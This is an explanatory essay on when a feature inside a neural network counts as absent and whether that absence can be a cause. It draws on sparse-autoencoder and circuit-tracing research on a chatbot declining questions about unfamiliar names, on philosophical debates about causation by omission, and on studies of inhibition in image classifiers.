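# When a feature in a neural network counts as absent, and whether its absence can be a cause

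## How a feature comes to be called present or absent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in this field often describe a network's internal state as a collection of *features*. These are properties of the input that the network supposedly represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "this name is a familiar one". On any given input, a few features are on and most are off, and researchers usually explain the output by tracing how the features that were on led to it. Sometimes, though, the explanation cites a feature that was off. For example, when a chatbot declines to answer a question about an obscure person, a researcher might say it declined because no feature for familiar names was active. Whether such an explanation can be literally true depends on whether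 absences can cause anything and on what it takes for a feature to be absent.

### Directions and amounts

While a network processes a text, it holds a list of numbers, called an *activation vector*, at each layer and each position in the text. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the stream at a given layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything earlier components have added. Those components are attention modules, which mostly move information between positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform it at one position.

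A single number in the list usually doesn't stand for one feature. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates as meaningful. So researchers look for *directions* instead. An activation vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a direction is an arrow of length one. The *projection* measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction, and is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (3, 4) has projection 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the vector (4, −3) has projection 0, and (−3, −4) has projection −5.

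*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in this way. It notes that the next layer can then read off a feature easily, because a typical layer begins with this kind of multiply-and-sum. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks store concepts this way and that the projection approximately measures the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list a fair number of counterexamples.

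The vocabulary of presence and absence needs something more, namely that a feature comes in amounts from zero upwards. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states this assumption outright. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …

where each f is a feature's direction, each α is a non-negative number, and the sum runs only over the features "present in the input". An absent feature is simply one with no term in the sum. *Llama Scope* (2024) has the same picture in words (the direction indicates that a concept is there, the magnitude how strongly), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still builds its toy model on a list of sparse, non-negative feature values. On this assumption zero means "none", as with grams of sugar in a cup of tea. Without it, zero might be more like zero degrees Celsius, which is not an absence of temperature.

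Nothing forces the assumption on anyone. Barez and colleagues let the strengths in their version of the sum be any real numbers, which leaves open whether a negative one would signal an absence or an opposite. And even if amounts do start at zero, the amount of a feature and the projection along its direction are different quantities. Networks seem to store more features than their vectors have entries, an arrangement known as *superposition*, and the directions then cannot all be at right angles. Write wᵢ for the unit direction of feature i and xᵢ for its amount. The projection of the activation vector h along wᵢ is

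wᵢ·h = xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times wᵢ·wⱼ)

The first term is the quantity we want to measure, and the rest is interference from other features. Suppose two directions overlap with wᵢ·wⱼ = 0.3, feature i is at zero, and feature j has amount 2. The projection along wᵢ is then 0.6, even though feature i is absent by stipulation. So a non-zero projection does not prove that a feature is present, and we need a method for deciding which small projections to attribute to interference.

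### What "inactive" means in a sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. The standard tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns a *dictionary* of directions, usually many more than the activation vector has entries, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of SAEs on the open Qwen3 language models, and they give the usual two equations:

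f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line encodes x. W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row for each dictionary entry, called a *latent*. The encoder multiplies each row element by element with the activation vector x, sums the products, and adds that latent's constant from b_enc. The result is the latent's *pre-activation*, which the function σ converts into the latent's value in f. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some designs keep only pre-activations above a higher threshold. The second line decodes f. It multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's value in f, then adds the results and a constant vector b_dec to get x̂, an approximation of x.

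If three latents have pre-activations of 2.1, −0.1 and −7, their values after the ReLU are 2.1, 0 and 0. The decoder adds 2.1 times the first latent's direction and nothing for the other two. From f alone, we can't tell that the second latent was much closer to activating than the third. Researchers call both *inactive*, which means only that their values in f are exactly zero.

How many latents end up inactive is also partly a setting. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, in the basic version

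‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ adds up the sizes of the latents' values and λ fixes the price of keeping them on. He and colleagues trained SAEs for the smallest of their Qwen3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and aimed at an average of either 80 or 160 active ones. With 65,000 latents and 80 active, all but roughly one in eight hundred read zero. Aim for 160, and about twice as many things count as present in the same activations of the same model. This doesn't make the zeros arbitrary, as the SAE still has to reconstruct x well with whatever it leaves on. But it does mean that a zero records a trade-off as well as a measurement.

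Neither equation contains a term for concepts. A person or an automated pipeline labels a latent afterwards ("French text", "familiar name") by looking through the inputs that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. The label is therefore based mostly on cases where the latent is on, which seems a weak basis for concluding that the concept is missing when the latent is off.

### Three things called absence

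"The feature was absent" can mean that the concept is missing from the input, that the network has no representation of it, or that a latent's activation is zero. People easily confuse these claims, but any one of them can be true while another is false.

A feature can be active even when the word for its concept does not appear in the input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the sentence opening "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". "Texas" features were active, although the prompt does not contain the word "Texas". When the researchers suppressed these features and switched on "California" features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A later review across several laboratories by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes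 the same intermediate step in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model. One could count Texas as present in the input because the prompt implies it, but then "in the input" covers whatever a competent reader would infer, and one can no longer check for absence by looking at the text.

A feature that is inactive on some input differs from one that the network does not represent at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses a toy model in which a list of feature values x₁, x₂, … passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. The layer holds the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the vector that stands for feature i. A feature is inactive on an input when xᵢ = 0. If the layer is too narrow, training may also leave some features unrepresented by shrinking their vectors wᵢ to a length of about zero. The product xᵢwᵢ is zero or close to it in both cases, so they can't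 be told apart from the layer's contents on a single input. They can be told apart over many inputs, because only a represented feature ever contributes to the sum. An unrepresented feature might explain why a network treats all inputs of some kind alike, but it can hardly explain why two inputs led to different outputs, which is what explanations by an absent feature are normally for.

In *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies the Haiku study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each candidate latent was active on only some of the prompts, so each read zero at least once when Haiku was about to produce the word it supposedly stood for. They also note that their dictionaries are too small to have an entry for every concept the model might know.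 A concept without an entry has no latent that could read zero.

### The unwatered plant and the unfamiliar name

Causation by absence is an old topic in philosophy. In the stock example, Anna fails to water her plant and the plant dies. We would ordinarily say that her failure caused the death, but many philosophers take causes to be events, and a failure to water seems to be the non-occurrence of an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes several responses. One is that causes are facts, and it is a fact that Anna did not water the plant. Another is that absences cause nothing; David Armstrong held that omissions "are not part of the real driving force in nature". A third, suggested by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is that the negative statement describes by contrast something that did happen. If Anna took a stroll when she should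 have been watering, "her failure to water the plant" could refer to the stroll.

Another tradition treats causes as values of variables. Here, the cause is the value "no" of the variable "whether Anna waters the plant". This suits neural networks well, because everything in them is already a variable with a value, and zero is a number like any other. But the fit may be misleading, because writing a failure to water as 0 won't convince someone who doubts that such a failure can kill a plant.

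The best-known network case comes from the same study of Haiku. The user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologises and replies that it cannot find a definitive record of such a sports figure. To trace this reply, Lindsey and colleagues used a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of a network's MLP blocks from a sparse set of active units. Theirs had 30 million units, which they call features. Some features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The input to this group came largely from features that fire on user-assistant conversations in general, which is the basis for the claim that declining is on by default. Unfamiliar-name features added to that input.

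When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker, and in the traced connections, features for known entities and known answers inhibited them. When the researchers switched on the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

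One of Haiku's mistakes is consistent with this. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active on this prompt, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer.

Haiku answers about Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off, and it declines about Batkin because the known-entity features are off. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's inactivity, when other features have suppressed it, may be key to a response, but their diagrams, called attribution graphs, cannot show this by default. In such a graph, the influence of one feature on another is the source's activation times a connection weight, so a source at zero has exactly zero influence however strong the connection. That zero follows from how they define influence,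 so it isn't much evidence about whether an absence can be a cause. To find the inactive features that mattered, they compared pairs of prompts, like Jordan and Batkin, and picked out features that were on in at least one of the two.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues had already found SAE directions that separate known from unknown entities, and had used them to make a model refuse questions about known entities and invent attributes for unknown ones. This supports the link between recognition and declining. But Lindsey and colleagues report that activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline in the Jordan prompt, and that they generally had to push features far beyond their original levels to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

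Work from 2026 complicates the "default" part in particular. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models on questions with and without an available answer. Components that favour answering build up their effect in earlier layers, and components that favour abstaining correct for it later, often too weakly. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This looks more like answering by default, but it does not refute the Haiku mechanism, because the study covers different models, uses questions that are not mainly about unfamiliar names, and analyses whole attention heads and MLP blocks. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones and yet pushes the output towards making something up. So a network can register that a name is unfamiliar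 without this leading it to decline. The Haiku mechanism is best taken as one documented arrangement among several possible ones.

### A network small enough to argue about

Real cases bring too many disputes at once, so it helps to have a network in which nobody can disagree about the facts. Let its stream have two coordinates. The coordinate k is the amount of the feature "familiar name", and m is the amount of some unrelated feature. A single unit D reads the stream and pushes towards declining:

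D = max(0, 1 − 2k)

The 1 is a drive present on every input, and it serves as the default. The −2k is inhibition from the familiar-name feature. When k = 0, D = 1 and the network declines to answer. When k = 1, the sum inside the brackets is −1, so D = 0 and the network answers. D does not depend on m.

This simplification combines the known-entity and known-answer features into one number, drops the unfamiliar-name features, and assumes that the directions for k and m are known and at right angles, so there is no cross-talk. It also settles two of the three senses of absence by assuming that the network represents familiarity and that k is zero exactly when the input contains no familiar name. That leaves only the case where a represented feature is zero while something happens downstream.

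Suppose the network receives an unfamiliar name, k is 0, D is 1, and the network declines. Did the absence of k cause it to decline? People who agree that setting k to 1 would have switched D off can still disagree about whether "the absence of k" refers to anything in the network that could be a cause.

Nobody seems to have argued this whole question for neural networks in these terms, but published work suggests three answers. The first is that the absence lies in the description, since the constant drive produces the declining and "k was absent" describes the network's state by saying what it was not. The second is that the absence is a fact about inhibition, because D combines a constant drive with a negative weight from k. *What is Missing?* (Hesse et al., 2026) describes this construction as a way for a neuron to encode that a concept is absent. The third is that the claim is true or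 false only relative to a causal model, which is a choice of variables and of which value of each counts as normal.

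## The case that absence lies in the description

Perhaps "absent" is only a way of describing a state and doesn't pick out a special kind of state. If so, a network contains no class of absences, and it makes little sense to ask what such a class can cause. The best case for this view starts from language, where philosophers have looked, with little success, for a test that sorts statements into positive and negative ones.

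### No test for a negative statement

Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, gave the classic argument in his essay "Negation" (1919), translated in *Translations from the Writings of Gottlob Frege*. If we use negative words to sort sentences into affirmative and negative, we get opposite verdicts on sentences with the same meaning. "Christ is immortal" counts as negative because of its prefix, while "Christ lives for ever", which means the same, counts as affirmative. Likewise, "Christ does not live for ever" counts as negative, but its equivalent "Christ is mortal" counts as affirmative.

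Frege also thought that logic has no use for the distinction. If the accused is innocent provided he was in Rome that day, and he was in Rome, it follows that he is innocent. The inference works equally well with "was not in Berlin" in place of "was in Rome", because the rule behind it (from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q") applies whether or not p contains a "not". Frege held that a technical term belongs in a science only if it is necessary, or at least useful, for stating the science's laws. "Negative thought" fails this test, and he proposed to drop it until somebody found a reliable criterion, which he doubted would happen.

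He rejected a special act of denial for similar reasons. When a jury answers "no" to the question whether the accused was in Berlin, it asserts that he was not in Berlin. This requires only ordinary assertion and the word "not", without a second, negative kind of assertion.

Bertrand Russell believed in negative facts, but he had no test for telling them from positive ones. Kühl (2012), in *The Negativity of Negative Propositions*, recounts that when someone at one of Russell's lectures asked for a test, he replied that there was no formal one and that you had to consider what the words meant. He thought the distinction would always be obvious in a perfect logical language, but he never worked that language out far enough to show it.

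A. J. Ayer discussed the subject in 1952, in a paper also called "Negation". *More on negation*, a contribution to the debate about Ayer's paper, uses the made-up word "eulb" for every colour other than blue. A tomato is therefore eulb. Calling it "not blue" seems to report that something is missing, and calling it "eulb" seems to report a property it has, but the tomato is the same in both cases.

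### The small network with its labels exchanged

We can do to the small network what "eulb" does to colour words. Its unit D pushes towards declining to answer, and D = max(0, 1 − 2k), where k is the amount of the feature "familiar name". Define

n = 1 − k

and call n the amount of the feature "unfamiliar name". Since k = 1 − n, the expression 1 − 2k becomes 1 − 2(1 − n), which is 2n − 1. So

D = max(0, 2n − 1)

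| k | n | 1 − 2k | 2n − 1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In terms of k, the network declines because a feature is absent, so nothing inhibits the constant drive of 1. In terms of n, it declines because a feature is present and adds 2 to a constant of −1. The network is the same in both descriptions. We have only written an existing number differently, as when we call a glass three quarters empty instead of a quarter full.

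Frege's point about laws applies well to this small network. Its law is the equation for D, which uses the same multiplication and sum for every value of k. We can state that law without the word "absent", and the network uses the same operation to read a feature whether or not the feature is there.

Some of the numbers that researchers report do change with the label, though. In an attribution graph, where influence is activation times weight, the influence of k on D when the network declines is 0 × (−2) = 0, while the influence of n on D is 1 × 2 = 2. Both scores describe the same state, so we should not conclude from the score alone that the absence of k did nothing, or that it did a great deal.

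However, n is also 1 when the input contains no name at all, as in "What is 7 × 8?", because the amount k is zero there too. Kühl makes the relevant distinction for sentences, arguing that "S is not P" is a true contradictory of "S is P" only if S exists and could have been P. "Unfamiliar name" is therefore an accurate label for n only if we restrict the network to questions about a named person. Otherwise n means "no familiar name", which is again a negative description.

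In Haiku, a real network, the known-entity features and the unfamiliar-name features are separate. Rewriting "the known-entity features were off" as "the unfamiliar-name features were on" would therefore make a different claim, which might be false. We can always recode a single number, but the recoded number may not match another feature with a convenient English name.

Replacing grammar with a test of how much a statement tells us gives the wrong result for the network. On this test, the less informative statement is the negative one. "This chalk is not red", for example, leaves open which colour the chalk has. Kühl speaks of *sheer* negativity when a statement reports that something is absent without reporting that anything else is present. In the network, however, "k = 0" fixes the value of k exactly, whereas "k is above zero" leaves it open. The test would therefore class "a familiar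 name is present" as negative and "no familiar name is present" as positive, which is the reverse of what we wanted.

Kühl thinks that some statements really are negative, in various ways that we must work out case by case. "Pierre is blind" is one of them, though its grammar is affirmative. His most relevant example is drought. At a low enough level of physical description, different processes go on in a plant with water and a plant without it, and we can describe both by the components that are there, without mentioning absence. We need to mention it once we describe the plant as a living thing, for which water is a vital condition. The arithmetic of a network is a low-level description in this sense. To speak of absence at a higher level, we would have to say what the network needs, which is much less clear than with plants. For example, when k is zero and the network declines to answer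 about an obscure person, it may be doing what its developers wanted.

### Whether there is anything there to do the causing

A separate argument grants that some things are absent and concludes that they can't cause anything, because there is nothing there to do the causing. It doesn't rely on the claim that positive and negative are hard to tell apart. Helen Beebee (2004) defends it in "Causing and Nothingness". She starts from the view, familiar from the case of Anna's plant, that causes are events. If Flora doesn't water her neighbour's orchids, her failure is not an event, so it can't be a cause of their death.

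This view conflicts with common sense, but Beebee replies that believers in causation by absence can't accommodate common sense either. Suppose they say that an event's absence causes an effect if the effect would not have happened had the event occurred. Flora's failure to water the orchids then counts as a cause of their death, but so does everyone else's failure, since the orchids would have lived if anyone had watered them. By the same test, the absence of geranium-eating koalas is one cause of a geranium's surviving the winter.

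People who think absences can be causes can add conditions to limit which absences count. They might require that the absence be abnormal or break some norm, but then causation depends on human standards. Whether that is a defect is a question for the view that causation is relative to default values. They might instead require that the missing event could easily have happened, but Beebee sees no principled way to say how easily. She concludes that no objective feature separates the absences that are causes from those that are not.

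The problem of too many absences is at least as bad in a network. Suppose we replace k with a separate coordinate for each name the network knows, each inhibiting D with a weight of −2. When the question is about Michael Batkin, all of these coordinates are zero, and D would have been 0 if any one of them had been 1. So the network declined because of the absence of Michael Jordan, of Napoleon, and of every other familiar name. In a sparse autoencoder, too, nearly all latents are zero on any given input. Not every inactive latent could have changed the output, but we should still expect a very large number of candidate causes.

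Beebee accepts explanations that mention absences. She relies on the philosopher David Lewis's account, on which to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, with or without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is informative, although there is no event of somebody-or-other's shooting him in addition to the particular shot. Similarly, from "the orchids died because Flora failed to water them" we learn that their history included no watering by Flora, and that if she had watered them, the roots would have taken up the water, and so on. On this view, "the network declined because k was absent" can be true even though "the absence of k caused it to decline" is false. We learn from the first sentence that no inhibition came from k, and what would have happened if some had. Researchers who compare the Jordan and Batkin prompts seem to want just this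 information, so to accept Beebee's view they would have to give up little more than the verb "cause".

Lewis held that absences can be causes, though he did not believe that absences are things. In "Void and Object" he points out that a void would kill you within minutes, and Beebee quotes his verdict on the proposal that absences never cause anything: "Simply to state this response is to complete the reductio against it." Schwarz (2002), in *Doing without absences*, compares Lewis's treatment to the way we talk about the average mother. "The average mother has 3.4 children" is true because of the numbers of mothers and children, even though the average mother does not exist. Likewise, "absence of food causes death" is true without there being any such thing as an absence of food.

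It follows that there can be causation without a thing that is the cause, so causation is not always a relation. *What's wrong with canberra-planning causation?*, another post on Schwarz's blog, explains this. As Beebee describes it, Lewis's proposal in "Void and Object" is that causation consists in dependence between propositions, which need not report that any event occurred. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis says that the missing cause is a problem for everyone, and that we can't avoid it by renaming causation involving absences.

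Beebee and Lewis agree that absences don't exist, but disagree about whether "cause" is still the right word. Beebee claims only that her view is no less plausible than accepting causation by absence. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* challenges her view, finding no compelling reason to reject causation by absence in arguments from physicalism or from positing fewer things. Either way, "absences cause things" is compatible with "absences don't exist" on Lewis's reading of the first claim, so the defender of the descriptive view can't simply infer that the first claim is false from the second.

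### What the recoding leaves in place

The arguments from Frege and Beebee are also hard to combine. Beebee's needs a real difference between something that is there and something that isn't, but the recoding was supposed to show that there is no such difference between k = 0 and n = 1. If it succeeds, k = 0 is a real state of the network, and we can't dismiss it as nothing. This is plausible even without the recoding, because when Flora doesn't water the orchids, there is no watering, whereas when k is zero, the network still holds a number for k and uses it to compute D.

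A defender who accepts the recoding should therefore say that the "absence" is an ordinary state described in negative terms. The dissertation *Absences as causes* argues that, in general, the absences we credit with effects are ordinary entities, and that we think otherwise because of the phrase "the absence of x caused y". On this view, absences are very often causes.

The ordinary state that is the absence of k is just k's having the value it has. It isn't the constant drive, although the drive pushes D up when k is zero. Identifying the absence with the drive faces an objection from Lewis, which *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* discusses. Suppose a gardener naps when he should be watering a plant, and someone proposes that his failure to water it was the nap. If he hadn't napped, he might have watched the news and the plant would still have died, but if he hadn't failed to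 water it, it would have lived. The plant's death depends on the nap and on the failure in different ways, so they can't be the same thing. The constant drive has a similar problem, since it is 1 for both Jordan and Batkin, and we can stop the network from declining by raising k without changing the drive.

D depends on that value whatever we call it. Raising k from 0 to 0.25 lowers D from 1 to 0.5, and so does lowering n from 1 to 0.75, which is the same change described differently. An engineer who wants the network to answer more often can make this change without deciding whether she is adding familiarity or removing unfamiliarity. After the recoding, "absence" no longer names a special kind of state, but D still depends on the value, and that dependence is most of what people want to know about when they ask why the network declined.

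The defender replies that if only the dependence survives, "causation by absence" is not a distinct kind of causation. D depends on k at 0 in the same way as it does at 0.25, and calling 0 an absence adds nothing to the causal explanation. This seems right, since nothing in the equation corresponds to a second kind of causation.

 

However, a defender who gives this answer can no longer say that the absence of k did nothing. "The network declined because k was zero" becomes an ordinary causal claim about the value of a variable, and in this network it is true. *The Absent Relata Problem* (Botterill and Lavelle, 2013) finds Beebee's account and two others unsatisfactory, and recommends combining contrastive explanation (why this happened rather than that) with a study of the processes that produce the effect. In this case, the contrastive explanation is that the network declined about Batkin,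 rather than answering as it did about Jordan, because k was 0 rather than 1, or equally because n was 1 rather than 0.

A stricter opponent might say that features never cause anything, present or absent, because the individual numbers in the activation vector do all the causing. Beebee discusses a similar idea from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. On their view, a glass breaks because it is fragile, but its molecular structure does the causing, and calling the glass fragile only indicates that it has some such structure. Perhaps "familiar name" relates to the numbers in a network as "fragile" relates to the molecules in a glass. But then the "Texas" features that helped Haiku get to "Austin" did no causing either, so the objection applies equally to present and absent features.

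### Whether networks treat zero differently

All this assumes that a network handles zero like any other value. The small network is built to do so. Each increase of 0.1 in k lowers D by 0.2 until k reaches 0.5, and further increases have no effect. D's response to k changes only at k = 0.5, where n is also 0.5, and this value is not an absence under either description.

Real networks might be different, and we can't settle this by analysing the word "absent". Kühl quotes the philosopher George Molnar as holding that a theory of what makes a property positive can't rest on a priori grounds alone. For networks, at least, researchers could test the question by setting the amount of a represented feature to a series of evenly spaced values and recording how much each step changes the output. They would have to fix a zero point first, and keep to amounts that occur on real inputs, since a network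 may behave oddly outside that range. If the step away from zero generally had about the same effect as the steps after it, across many features and several networks, the descriptive view would be considerably stronger.

A component that multiplies two features would count against this view. Suppose its output is k × m, where m is the amount of the unrelated feature. When k is zero, the output is zero whatever m is, but at any other value of k, the output depends on m. Renaming k doesn't remove this difference, because in terms of n the output is (1 − n) × m and the same state stands out, now at n = 1. So here the state we called an absence does differ from its neighbours. Transformers do contain multiplications, for instance in attention, where the network multiplies information from other positions by weights it computes from the input. Still, a component could just as well compute (1 −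 k) × m, and then the state that stands out would be k = 1, where the feature with the familiar name is fully present. A special role at zero would show that the network treats that state differently, but we would need a further reason to call the difference one between absence and presence.

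## The case that absence is a fact about inhibition

Two units in a network can have the same activation on a picture with no dog in it, but when we add a dog, one unit's activation drops and the other's doesn't change. The first unit's original activation seems to depend on the dog's absence, and we can find this out by experiment, without deciding which English words are negative. Perhaps, then, inhibition makes absence a real fact about the network and not just a way of describing its state.

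### A definition that needs no dictionary

Robin Hesse and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in *What is Missing?*. They hold an input x fixed apart from one concept, and let C be 1 if the concept is there and 0 if it isn't. A neuron with activation z *encodes the absence* of the concept, in the input context of x, if

z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0)

The definition requires that adding the concept would lower the activation. Unit D from the small network meets this definition because raising k lowers D's activation. The definition doesn't involve latents, so whether a neuron meets it doesn't depend on which sparse autoencoder we train, or whether we train one at all.

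To show that networks can contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues build one on top of a layer whose neurons detect the presence of concepts. The new neuron gets a negative weight from a concept's detector and a source of positive drive that keeps it active when the concept is missing. In D the drive is a constant, but it could also come from an average over the previous layer, or from another concept, in which case the neuron responds to that other concept only when the inhibiting one is missing. The concept's presence can also lower the neuron's activation without a negative weight, if the concept's detector has positive connections to every other neuron in the next layer and the network then normalises that layer.

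Simpler networks need negative weights to compute some functions. In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) prove that if a feedforward network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, raising some inputs without lowering any can't lower any output. Such a network can't compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output would have to rise when we switch on one input and fall when we switch on the other as well.

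We could remove the negative weight from D by measuring unfamiliarity instead of familiarity. Relabeling doesn't remove inhibition from XOR, because each input raises or lowers the output depending on the other input, however we label their values. So at least some inhibition doesn't come from our choice of labels.

### What the usual methods leave out

*Attribution* methods divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input, so they can only assign it to what is there. If a network recognises an Irish setter partly because no spaniel's snout is visible, an attribution map of the setter's photograph cannot highlight the missing snout. *Feature visualisation* searches for images or image patches that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and these leave out the concept that inhibits it.

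Hesse and colleagues propose a simple remedy for each. In *non-target attribution*, they compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures from other classes. Some of these contain a spaniel's snout, and if the snout counts against "Irish setter", it gets a negative attribution. Researchers must keep the sign, which many methods discard. For feature visualisation, they search for the input that gives the neuron its lowest pre-activation. Others had run both computations before but had not treated the results as evidence about absent concepts.

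The first test of the remedies uses a hand-built network that imitates a circuit in the fruit fly, where some neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. This helps the fly distinguish rightward motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions. The network compares neighbouring pixels in two consecutive frames to detect motion in each direction. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, and another averages the two. For the subtracting output, the standard methods highlight only rightward motion. The remedies also pick out leftward motion, as a negative attribution and as the least activating patch. For the averaging output, the lowest activation is zero, which correctly shows that nothing inhibits it.

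Because the researchers had chosen those weights themselves, they also trained a small network on 20,000 images, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels. Half of the images also had a green pixel, and the network's task was to identify them. It learned the same construction. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. That output averaged 0.22 on images without green and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel.

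### Photographs

The evidence from larger networks comes from three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For every channel (a neuron applied across the whole image) in the last main layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each and measured the activation again. The patch came either from a random image region or from one of the regions that activated the channel most or least. The table shows average activations. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, they used the lowest value over all positions in the image, so its numbers aren't comparable with the others.

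| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, pasting the least activating patches into a photograph lowered the activation much more than pasting random ones, so damage from the pasting can't explain the whole effect. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. It also appeared in earlier layers of ResNet-50, though it was weaker in the middle of the network.

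The researchers also looked at a few ResNet-50 channels that matter for particular classes. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited a channel that responded to Border Collies. This fits the idea that networks rule out similar classes. However, the researchers picked three patches by hand from each set of eight, and some of the full sets show several unrelated things.

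One reason for caution about the averages is that a ReLU discards the information that an image was strongly inhibiting, as *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) points out. With larger patches, the average in VGG19 fell to −0.38, which is possible only before the ReLU. A strongly negative value in the corner with the patch could therefore lower the average without affecting the next layer.

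Hesse and colleagues tested whether the patches change the network's answers. They took every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most for the answer, and pasted in the eight patches that activate that channel least. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch with a Leonberger in it may change the answer by adding evidence for "Leonberger" rather than through inhibition. When they allowed the patches to lower activations but not to raise any, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. This much smaller effect seems to be the better estimate of what inhibition alone contributes, though it may be too low because they chose the patches for only one channel per image.

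Nearly every channel meets the definition, but this is less impressive than it looks because the definition seems easy to meet. Hamblin and colleagues report that slightly more than half of the weights are negative in the ImageNet models they examined. With so many negative weights, it would be surprising if no image region in the dataset lowered a channel's activation more than a random region does.

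### Images that pull both ways

Hamblin and colleagues had already proposed a stricter way to look for inhibition that determines whether a feature is on. A "banana" feature isn't useful if it also activates for duck bills, and negative weights can prevent this. To see this effect, Hamblin and colleagues suggest looking at images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call *maximally tense images*. The feature would be on for a tense image if the negative weights didn't cancel the excitation, whereas it would be off anyway for an image that only inhibits it.

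They find such images by estimating how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature, then adding up the positive and negative contributions separately. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a feature for curves of one orientation is inhibited by curves of the opposite orientation. Some tense images contain both kinds of curve in different places. In others, the same spot both excites and inhibits the feature, so it is harder to tell what in the image causes each effect.

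The pattern that inhibits a feature is often hard to recognise as its opposite. In an experiment with 48 people, each participant saw six images that strongly activated a feature, then had to choose from nine others the one that would also activate it and the one that would inhibit it most. People were good at finding the activating image for features from every layer tested. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image for features in the first layer than for those in middle and late layers. In the first layer, the inhibiting image is often roughly the same pattern with the colours reversed. So even when something does inhibit a channel, we may have no good name for the thing whose absence the channel encodes.

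### A shortcut that also works in reverse

The most practical argument for encoded absences comes from a medical dataset. Many photographs of benign skin lesions in the ISIC collection show a colourful patch, and a network can learn to use the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

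The usual correction adds a training penalty when attribution for the correct answer falls on the patch. Since only benign images had patches, this stops the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign". The network can still use a patch as evidence against "malignant", in which case a missing patch favours "malignant". A second penalty therefore applies to attribution on the patch for the "malignant" output. The table gives the accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

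| Training | No patches | Patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for "benign" | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both outputs | 81% | 59% |

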